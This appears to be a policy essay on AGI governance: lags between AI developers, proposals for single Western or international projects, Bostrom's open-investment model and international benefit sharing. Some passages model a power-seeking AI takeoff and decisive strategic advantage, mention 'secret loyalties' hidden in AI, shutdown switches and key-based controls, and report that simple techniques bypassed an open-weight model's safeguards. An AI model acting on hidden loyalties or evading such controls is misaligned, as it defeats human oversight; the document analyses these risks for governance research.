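Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a leader three months ahead has 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times the follower's effective compute.

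| Lag | Tenfold a year | Hundredfold a year | Thousandfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |

These factors don't translate directly into ability. For example, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of software task they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag equals 0.8 doublings, or a factor of 1.74. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the same lag equals a factor of 2.3 in effective compute.

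Hundredfold annual growth would require a large change in where progress comes from. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, efficiency would have to improve about 30-fold a year, whereas the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite are between threefold and sixfold. More chips are unlikely to make up the difference soon, since Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year after that. The two right-hand columns of the table are therefore mostly about what would happen if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

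They also assume that the lag stays the same as growth speeds up. This is plausible if the follower is slow for reasons that faster research doesn't remove, such as waiting for a data centre or a licence. But suppose the leader has 1.8 times the follower's effective compute, and both speed up equally. The leader's advantage then stays at 1.8, while the lag shrinks from three months at tenfold annual growth to six weeks at hundredfold and one month at thousandfold. Copying could shrink the lag further. So acceleration doesn't automatically help the leader, and anyone forecasting that it will needs to explain why the follower can't accelerate too.

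Chips may be one reason for the American lead. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which equals about ten months of progress at tenfold annual growth. Yet Moonshot's best model is only three months behind the best American one. Chinese developers have evidently made up for much of the shortage, perhaps by copying methods or by concentrating their chips on fewer models. They would find this harder once both sides had good models, because the side with more chips could run more copies, an advantage that benchmarks don't measure.

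### Could today's leader win alone?

In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a rival survives only if an attack takes longer than a defence by more than the lag:

attack − defence > lag

Given its measured 42-day lag from October, Google would survive under this condition only if an attack took at least six weeks longer than a defence. The difference would have to be more than 93 days for the developer of the best open-weight model, and more than 177 days for Amazon, if Ergo is its best model. With the cybersecurity lag, the difference would have to be six or seven months. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is enough for the leader to win.

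Suppose an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 10, so that a developer survives if it is less than 90 days behind the leader. Google would survive with 48 days to spare, while Moonshot would miss the cutoff by three days and Amazon by almost three months. OpenAI and Anthropic have been so close that whichever was behind would probably survive too, leaving the world with several powers, all of them American companies.

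The lag in the model is the time between one power-seeking AI beginning its takeoff and a second beginning its own, and nobody has observed either moment. The gap between two public releases is a rough stand-in for this lag. If the leader's private model were a further three months ahead, Google's lag would be about 133 days, and Google would lose in the same example.

Faster AI would not necessarily change the result. If attack time, defence time and lag all became ten times shorter, the difference between attack and defence times would be nine days and Google's lag about four, so Google would still survive. It would lose if its lag stayed at 42 days while attack and defence times shrank that much.

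Cybersecurity offers some evidence about real attacks and defences, though only those carried out by people using AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The lag gave defenders time to prepare because the leader chose to help them, whereas in the model the leader is assumed to use its lead to attack.

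After finding a flaw, defenders still have to fix it and get the fix to users. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to work out how to attack the unprotected versions. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, although the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Defence time therefore includes the days or weeks before people install a fix. Better AI can write fixes faster, but it does not make people install them sooner, and this delay favours a single winner by slowing defence.

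The close race also affects who would agree to share. Bostrom thought rivals would accept an agreement most readily while none of them knew who would win. First place on a leading index changed hands within three weeks in autumn 2026, and each of the three companies at the front has a real chance of losing, which gives it a selfish reason to sign. Developers six months behind have an even stronger reason, but less to offer in return.

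## Proposals for one Western or international project

The US government could turn the three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, into a single Western project by merging them or by shutting down all but one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could handle the arrival of AGI and superintelligence, published the paper.

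### What a merger would change

A sole Western project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to hurry at the expense of safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain separate companies from racing, and teams within one project can still race one another. Competition sometimes makes companies more careful, because they look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

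The project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A bigger American lead would give the project more time to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, a period when they think safety work is especially valuable. Pooling chips could enlarge the lead. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, three equal companies that trained one model together would gain nearly six months. But if China merged three equal companies in response, the gap would return to its original size. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, or it might provoke China into blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had created the project to beat China could also find it hard to pause, however large its lead.

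Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A sole project would have no rival with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so it could keep them and leave everyone else with weaker ones. It would probably also be closer to the government, since it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects. These conditions would make a coup easier. One danger is *secret loyalties*, hidden tendencies in an AI to serve its developers or some small group, which would be harder to find if few outsiders had the skill to look.

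A well-designed project would concentrate less power. For example, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think these rules would be less reliable than competition, because a powerful project could abandon the rules, whereas a company that stops offering good products loses customers to its rivals.

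The last variable is how well developers can protect a model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft. One project has fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Suppose three companies each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one company loses its weights is then 27%, and any of the three models would bring the thief close to the frontier. A merged project would be safer unless the extra attention raised its risk above 27%. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably keep weights from weaker thieves but might not stop China, which has more resources and would have a stronger motive after the merger. They also expect the government could secure several companies if it chose to, though they say they are not security experts.

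Their best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They hold this view tentatively, and think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is greater than the difference between the two arrangements.

They also deny that one project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Those models would be about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and four months behind if it grew a thousandfold. The rule would therefore limit the leader's advantage in effective compute to a factor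 of ten at any growth rate, while a rule that made it share models after a year would allow a factor of a thousand at the faster rate.

Some readers thought the analysis undervalued delay, because a central project that slowed AI down would give researchers more time to make it safe. The reply was that bureaucracy slows work indiscriminately and makes people less competent, just when reducing the risks will take competence. Another reader feared that a careless political appointee might end up in charge.

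The most important disagreement was about the danger from AI itself. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a tenth but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger would then lower the AI risk by one point if that risk started at 10%, which is less than the three points it adds, but by five points if it started at 50%. Two people who agree about a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to have one because they start from different estimates of the AI risk.

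### The satellite precedent

Several governments could also own a project together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent, Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites but trailed the Soviet Union in the wider space race. The telephone company AT&T planned a satellite system that would mostly have served rich countries, since most international calls were between the United States and Europe. The government wanted a network that also reached developing countries, to win influence there. President Kennedy announced the plan in May 1961, and in August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to carry it out with other nations. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed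 interim agreements that set up Intelsat. Its first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Members' votes depended on how much they used the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. Its share would shrink as more countries joined but could not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the United States' share, so some European members had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if a deadlock lasted 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but could not block them if those three countries voted with the United States.

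In exchange for these terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technical lead to be smaller. The new agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began to transfer management from COMSAT to Intelsat.

Intelsat also shared benefits through its prices. It could not charge some countries more than others, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Forethought says they would otherwise have paid much more. But the arrangement depended on the support of rich members, who lost interest once cheaper alternatives were available and the Cold War was over. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

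The promise to renegotiate is the hardest part to copy. The United States accepted a smaller vote in 1973 partly because its dominance was fading, as it had expected. A country with a decisive lead in AI might become more dominant during the interim period, and would then have little reason to give up control when it ended. The military uses of AGI would also make members more reluctant to share technology than they were to share satellite technology.

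In one respect, some American allies would be in a stronger bargaining position than they were in 1964. The United States could have launched satellites without them, but leading AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. This dependence could also slow the negotiations.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill worked out an AI version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its stated aim is to develop advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" while preventing destructive uses. There would be nine founding members:

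- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence
- the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry

Other countries and large companies could join later by buying shares. MacAskill would invite China and leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to accept.

The project would pay one or more existing companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence. The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Members could not use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model unless the project approved and could check that the model would not automate much of AI research.

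| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

Voting power would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

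The second condition, that five other founders agree, would prevent the United States from making every major decision by itself if companies bought the entire 23%. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so at most 77% of the shares would then carry votes, and the American 52% would amount to at least 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. But MacAskill's draft treaty, which follows the proposal, mentions only the two-thirds vote.

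The founders' combined 67% is also just over two-thirds, so voting together they could pass any major decision even if every later member voted against it.

Votes would have little effect if the United States seized the AI. To guard against this, the project would place half of its computing power outside the country and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could use them without the consent of two-thirds. These measures would have to work against a government with help from the most capable AI in the world.

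The main argument for the plan is that a project with no close competitor could stop for a few months during an intelligence explosion to study its models. A company six weeks ahead of its rival could not safely do that. To get far enough ahead, MacAskill would fund training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. At tenfold annual growth, a run ten times larger gives a one-year lead. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over the final stages, but the tradeoff is a bad one if the project then fails to pause.

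MacAskill compares the plan with three alternatives. An international project would be more legitimate than a purely American one, more likely to share its gains formally, and harder for one government to turn into a dictatorship. Compared with regulated private companies, it would reduce racing but concentrate power and perhaps slow innovation. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate still, but MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. He tentatively prefers the coalition. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively prefer several companies to one Western project, and much of the disagreement depends on whether other governments could restrain the United States from inside the project.

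### From project to government

The stakes would be higher if the project came to govern the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out how this could happen without anyone planning it:

1. A project learns to make AGI follow instructions, and its governing board has the final say over what those instructions are.
2. In a fast takeoff, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless others act quickly. It can then disarm them, outproduce them or prevent them from building superintelligence of their own.
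3. The board then decides how much power to give back.

The result would be a singleton, and the project's voting rules would be the start of a world constitution. Forethought does not predict this outcome but thinks the chance is high enough to affect how people design the project.

A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government can watch it and take it over. No higher authority can do this to a government. A coalition of governments would be even harder for outsiders to stop, since it could include the whole chip industry and would leave fewer powerful countries outside. Forethought still favours the coalition, because a member that turned authoritarian would face opposition from the others. This makes a coalition less likely than a single government to become a tyranny, but if it did, nobody outside would be strong enough to resist it.

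*AGI and World Government* draws several design features from this possibility. It favours a project led by democratic governments under an interim agreement, so that people can design the permanent arrangement later with help from AI. Votes should be weighted, because equal votes for each country would give a citizen of a small state at least 100 times the influence of an American. The weights should also be fixed, because after AGI a country might be able to multiply its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and take control under one person, one vote. However, fixed weights could become badly out of date as populations change.

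The argument for limiting the project to democracies is partly numerical. Moving from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, whereas moving from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. If the aim is to represent a wide variety of moral views, the first step probably achieves most of it. But the other nine-tenths of humanity have no vote whether one ruler or a group of democracies is in control, and they may reasonably care more about that than about the variety of views among voters.

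Even a benevolent project would leave everyone else dependent on its goodwill. Critics of centralisation think this is wrong in itself, much as slavery is wrong even when the master is kind. They also expect power to corrupt, because people behave decently partly out of need for one another's cooperation, and whoever controlled a dominant project would no longer need that cooperation. The problem is less severe in a coalition because its members still need one another, but they may need nothing from outsiders.

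Rival states that expect the project to dominate them could steal its weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. MacAskill thinks some might even threaten war over a purely American project. A bid for monopoly could therefore cause the conflict that its supporters want to avoid. A larger and more obvious project would also be easier to identify as a target.

Forethought proposes giving outsiders substantial benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Whether this works depends mostly on whether outsiders believe the promises. Suppose a rival state values being shut out at 0, sharing in the benefits at 40, and attempting sabotage, with all its risks, at 30. It will prefer peace only if it thinks the project is more than 75% likely to keep its promises. Doubling the benefits to 80 would lower that threshold to about 38%, so larger benefits can make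 up for some distrust. But if the rival thinks that a project with superintelligence could break any promise without consequences, no offer will be large enough.

### What the US government has done

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, left the companies separate. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee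 AI safety.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance. None of these milestones concerns who will gain from AI. The Accord is closer to the regulated competition that Hadshar and Davidson prefer than to a merger, but so far the regulation is voluntary.

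Companies that tried to cooperate more closely without the government could run into antitrust law. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

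The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, but they object to rivals deciding together to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". A court might not treat four executives' public statements as an agreement. But a private joint project would go much further than those statements, and OpenAI might too if it kept its old promise to assist a rival that was close to AGI. Amodei had anticipated the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them.

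Antitrust law therefore mainly hinders a merger that the companies arrange themselves. Congress could create an exception by statute, as it created COMSAT, so the law makes a single project more likely to begin with the government than with the companies.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for government ownership, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction, and argued that a few rich owners should not control it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear comparisons of this kind were misdirecting AI policy. The comparison is also relevant to whether a project would share its benefits. The Manhattan Project made a weapon, which its owner had good reason to keep from others, whereas most of AGI's value would probably come from commercial uses that people abroad could buy.

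### Who counts when a coalition governs?

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. He admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give any other country a say. The common-good principle requires that everybody benefit, not that everybody govern, so whether the plan meets it depends largely on what people outside the founding countries receive.

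A country that stays out of the project can be "in good standing" if it has verifiably not trained frontier models without permission and has not attacked a member. It could then buy restricted access to the project's models and trade in products that AI had helped develop. The project would promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and would give it a fair share of newly valuable resources, possibly including some in space. The country would also receive part of the 10% of shares set aside for such countries. Half of that 10% is divided equally among them and half by population.

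Suppose the project pays out $10 trillion a year, and 190 countries with a total of eight billion people are in good standing. The reserved shares would bring in $1 trillion a year.

- A country of 1.4 billion people would receive about $64 for each of them.
- A country of 100,000 people would receive about $26,000 for each of them.
- The United States would receive more than $15,000 per person from its own 52%, though it would also have paid for 52% of the investment.

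Equal division among countries causes the huge gap between the first two, for the same reason that Forethought rejects equal votes. Dividing the whole 10% by population would give everyone $125. That would satisfy Bostrom and colleagues' criterion of universal benefit, which requires only some share, but it would be hard to call a commensurate reward for the risk. Cheap access to the models could be worth far more to people than the dividend, depending on the restrictions.

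The money would also go to governments. A dictator who followed the rules could keep all of it, while people whose government broke them would get nothing and lose AI-related trade, even if they had no say in the decision. If China refused the terms, more than a sixth of humanity would be in that position. The plan uses the threat of exclusion to discourage dangerous projects elsewhere, so removing it would weaken the safety case. The project could limit the harm by paying people directly where possible and exempting goods such as medicines from the trade ban. Selling shares in AI developers to investors worldwide would also bypass governments, though it would favour people with money to invest.

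If the project were American, American policy would determine how foreigners benefit, and US voters could change that policy at any election. Several competing companies would probably offer the world better access than a monopoly, as Hadshar and Davidson expect, but only to customers who can pay. A project led by the United Nations would come closest to representing everyone, but governments would still speak for their people, including many who never chose their government.

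The principle's other requirement, widely shared ethical ideals, is awkward for a coalition of democracies. MacAskill's draft treaty would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person, which people almost everywhere could accept. But one of Forethought's reasons for excluding most countries is a survey of 24 of them, in which 64% approved of being governed by a strong leader or by the military. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. The coalition would protect democracy partly by excluding people who are less attached to it. That may well be wise, but its founders could not then claim that their ideals came from humanity as a whole.

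## Sharing through ownership, access or computing power: two proposals of 2025

MacAskill proposes that governments jointly own a new AGI project. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed an arrangement closer to the present one, in which companies would build AGI under a government's rules and people and states everywhere could buy shares in those companies. In the same year the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a broader survey of ways to share AI's benefits between countries.

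### Shares for anyone who can buy them

Bostrom's model has five elements:

- **Wide international ownership.** Individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Even the host country's rivals may invest.
- **Protection from seizure.** The company borrows legal devices from oil and mining firms that work in unstable countries, and puts some of its data centres abroad. Governments promise not to nationalise it or tax it punitively.
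- **Stronger corporate governance.** The board might meet more often than usual, for example, and have its own resources for oversight.
- **A government framework.** The host government sets safety standards and can block a product or halt development. If AI changes too fast for legislation, officials might work inside the company.
- **International agreements.** Countries add whatever treaties they find desirable and feasible.

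A share of the profits need not bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, a second class carries 10 and a third carries 1,000. If a company issued a billion ordinary shares and a million third-class shares, the third-class owners would have half the votes and about a thousandth of the profits. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be spread widely, but he would let the company reserve the shares with more votes for founders, or for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

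The model can have one leading company (OGI-1) or several (OGI-N). To give a single company a long lead, governments might subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy those rivals. It could then pause for safety work without being overtaken. With several companies, governments would do none of this, and the arrangement would be close to today's. Competition would pass more of the gains to customers through lower prices, but if one company refused to sell a harmful product, another might sell it instead. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

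The number of companies matters to investors. Suppose a state of 50 million people owns 0.1% of a company that grows to be worth $100 trillion without issuing new shares. The stake is then worth $100 billion, or $2,000 per citizen. Now suppose there are five companies, of which one reaches $100 trillion and four fail. A state that invested only in one of the four gets nothing. Bostrom suggests that investors hold shares in all the plausible contenders. A state with 0.1% of each would still have $2,000 per citizen.

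Anthropic raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). At that valuation, 0.1% of one company costs $1.5 billion, or $30 a head, and 0.1% of five such companies costs $7.5 billion. A state with $1.5 billion to spend could buy 0.02% of each of the five and be sure of $400 a head, or buy 0.1% of one and have a one-in-five chance of $2,000. The average is the same, but most governments would prefer the certainty. Buying shares in all five fails if the winner is a company or a government project that never sold shares to outsiders.

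The listing was also a step towards Bostrom's model. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reported that Americans could eventually own part of the company through the index funds in their retirement plans, and *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that European investors could buy shares in the offering. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, already had a stake and planned to keep it, according to *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (EconoTimes, 2026). But the $81 billion bought only about 5% of the company.

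### Property law against treaties

Bostrom compares his model with three others, named after the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb; CERN, Europe's shared laboratory for particle physics; and Intelsat, the satellite consortium that MacAskill took as his precedent.

| Model | Owners | Main source of money | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders anywhere | Private investors | Uses existing law and companies | Favours people with money |
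| Manhattan Project | One government | Its taxpayers | Could move quickly | Excludes every other country |
| CERN | Many governments | Their taxpayers | Fairer to other countries | Slow to set up, and hard to protect from spies |
| Intelsat | Member governments, by investment | Their taxpayers | Official standing, and perhaps lower US taxes for foreign members | Needs a treaty, and has no private owners to resist a seizure |

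None of the four would stop anyone else from building AGI. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up Intersputnik, a satellite system for socialist countries. A government that wanted a single project would also have to suppress other projects, and Bostrom thinks it could do so about as easily under his model as under a national project.

He draws on American history to argue for shares over treaties. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 that "full cooperation" on atomic energy would continue after the war. Once the bomb worked, the United States cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to recreate the technology at great expense. A later Act of Congress can override even a treaty that the Senate has ratified, leaving the other countries with no remedy in American courts. Shareholders are better protected because the Fifth Amendment requires due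 process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue to enforce it.

This protection has failed before. In 1935 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government cancel clauses that promised payment in gold. Emergency laws have also let the government freeze or seize foreigners' assets. In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader objected that under President Trump the US government could not credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom called this an overstatement, replying that foreigners still wanted American assets and that the yields on 30-year Treasury bonds were not especially high by historical standards.

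Bond yields are weak evidence of whether the government would seize the company. They reflect how likely the government is to repay ordinary debts, and seizing a company worth $100 trillion would be far more tempting than defaulting on those debts. Bostrom expects rich and powerful shareholders to oppose a seizure because they would lose money too. But American shareholders might gain from a law that forced only foreigners to sell, so he proposes that the government promise not to pass one.

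He also suggests a physical safeguard similar to MacAskill's switches. Foreign countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the company's American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. Like the switches, the keys might fail against a government that already had superintelligence.

### How close ownership comes to the common good

A company that works largely for its shareholders' profit doesn't meet the common-good principle that Bostrom stated in 2014, and he doesn't argue that it does. He presents the model as a second-best option for the years before full superintelligence, and would prefer a truly cooperative arrangement if one became possible.

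Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but he asks, "compared to what?" He makes the comparison using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of people share everything equally and nobody else has anything, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalised American project would have a coefficient of 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for the world's share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

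By the same formula, MacAskill's nine founding countries would score about 0.91 if their 760 million people owned equal shares of the whole project. His actual plan divides the shares less equally among those countries but leaves some for others. On this measure, open investment does better than a purely American project but only about as well as a coalition. Taxes might change this comparison, since governments would spend some of the revenue from AI profits on people who own no shares, although most of that revenue would go to the country where the company is based.

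The comparison also treats buying a stake as equivalent to being given one. Wei Dai, who commented on the paper, had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk from AI. A 0.1% stake cost $1 million then, and 1,500 times as much by the time the public could buy shares. The share price now includes the growth that investors already expect, so a new buyer makes an unusual profit only if the company does even better. Selling shares to everybody therefore spreads the gains and losses from future surprises widely, but leaves most of the gains so far with the early owners.

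Wei Dai objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors whose work had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. He would allow higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, provided the total rate stayed well below 100%.

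Governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them. This part of the model comes closest to the common-good principle, but it depends entirely on somebody choosing to pay. The girl in Azerbaijan who bears the risk of AI without having heard of it would get a stake only if her government or a donor bought one for her.

One reader argued that shareholders might also make AI more dangerous, because a company's duty to its investors would lead it to put faster deployment and profit ahead of safety. In response to similar worries, Bostrom said that officials and the heads of charities abuse their positions too, and that his model has two points at which someone can say no, the company and the host government, while a Manhattan Project has only one.

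The second veto is useful only if the two parties judge differently. Suppose each has a 50% chance of blocking a dangerous release. If they decide independently, the chance that the release goes ahead falls from 50% with one veto to 25% with two. But if both are anxious to beat China, they will tend to approve the same releases, and the chance stays close to 50%. Anthropic's listing will provide some evidence about how the company would judge. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, which may legally sacrifice some profit for a stated public purpose. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company would probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it lost billions of dollars.

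The model serves shared ethical ideals even less. Owners vote in proportion to their shares, so the values of the richest owners get the most weight. One commenter called this a "terrifyingly arbitrary" way to choose who should hold such power. Bostrom answers that the arrangement is temporary, and that people could design something better later with advice from superintelligent AI. The same commenter doubted that they would get the chance, because the most valuable company in history would be well placed to defend the rules that made it so valuable.

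### Three things to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers more than ownership and identifies three motives for sharing. The first is to help poorer countries grow, since nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. The second is to let countries develop and regulate AI according to their own values instead of depending on foreign systems. The third is geopolitical, because a leading state can use AI's benefits to win allies, open markets, or persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

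These motives can conflict. A government that shares AI to gain influence might require recipients to use only its own companies' cloud services, which would make it harder for them to develop their own AI industries.

Dennis and colleagues identify three things that countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Who could provide each one depends on the number of projects.

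| What is shared | With one project | With many projects | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, such as computing power, data and training methods | The project or its government must give up some of its lead | Governments, donors and cloud companies can each contribute | Yes, because recipients can build their own systems |
| Access to finished systems | One developer sets the terms for everyone | Developers compete on price, and any of them can publish a model | Less if the developer keeps control, much more if it publishes the weights |
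| Financial proceeds | One government can tax nearly all the profits | Several governments must tax, or firms must pledge together | Very little, unless recipients spend the money on chips |

Computing power is attractive to share because it has many uses. Governments could own a pool of it together, as they do with the equipment at CERN, or subsidise particular developers. Giving people cloud access is less risky than giving them chips, because the provider can watch for dangerous training runs and stop them. A sole project would probably be reluctant to share its computing power, because it could not use the same chips for its own models.

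Each resource is also of little use without the others. A country with many chips but few engineers can't do much with them, and in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so Dennis and colleagues would begin with cables, mobile networks and affordable devices, which help people however AI develops and add little danger.

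Access to finished systems saves a country the expense of building its own, but the price can still be too high. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20% of the average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix does, although some customers elsewhere would disguise their location to get the lower price.

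A sole developer could cover the cost by charging rich customers more. With several developers, a rival that served only rich customers could undercut any company that tried this. Competition would lower prices in general but make this kind of subsidy harder to sustain.

Access also involves a trade-off between safety and independence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and shut out abusive users. But the developer's government could use the same power to threaten a country whose hospitals and tax offices rely on the model. Publishing the weights removes that threat but makes it impossible to recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Dennis and colleagues list both misuse and coercion among the main challenges for benefit-sharing. With access to AI, measures against one tend to worsen the other.

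Controlled access may also be brief. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities, followed Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview by only about five months. A single project might have kept access controlled for much longer, but when there are many projects, control lasts only until the least cautious capable developer publishes its model.

Giving money is the least dangerous way to share, and recipients can spend it on what they need most. Companies could pledge part of their profits, or governments could tax AI and increase foreign aid. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded that target in 2023. Still, if AI made a donor's economy ten times larger and the donor kept giving the same percentage, its aid would grow tenfold without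 any new promise.

The form of sharing also affects the race between developers. If the leader promises its rivals a share of the proceeds, they lose less by being beaten and have less reason to cut corners. Dennis and colleagues, drawing on earlier models of competition, warn that sharing technology instead shortens the rivals' lag, so a country that had given up may decide that it can win after all. In terms of the Lag-Attack-Defense model, sharing technology makes a future with several powers more likely, while sharing money reduces the gain from winning without changing the lag.

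### What countries have received so far

Public programmes have been small. The examples that Dennis and colleagues collected run to January 2025:

| Programme | Amount | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Training and wider access in developing countries |
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners | £80 million (about $100 million) | AI for economic development in Africa |
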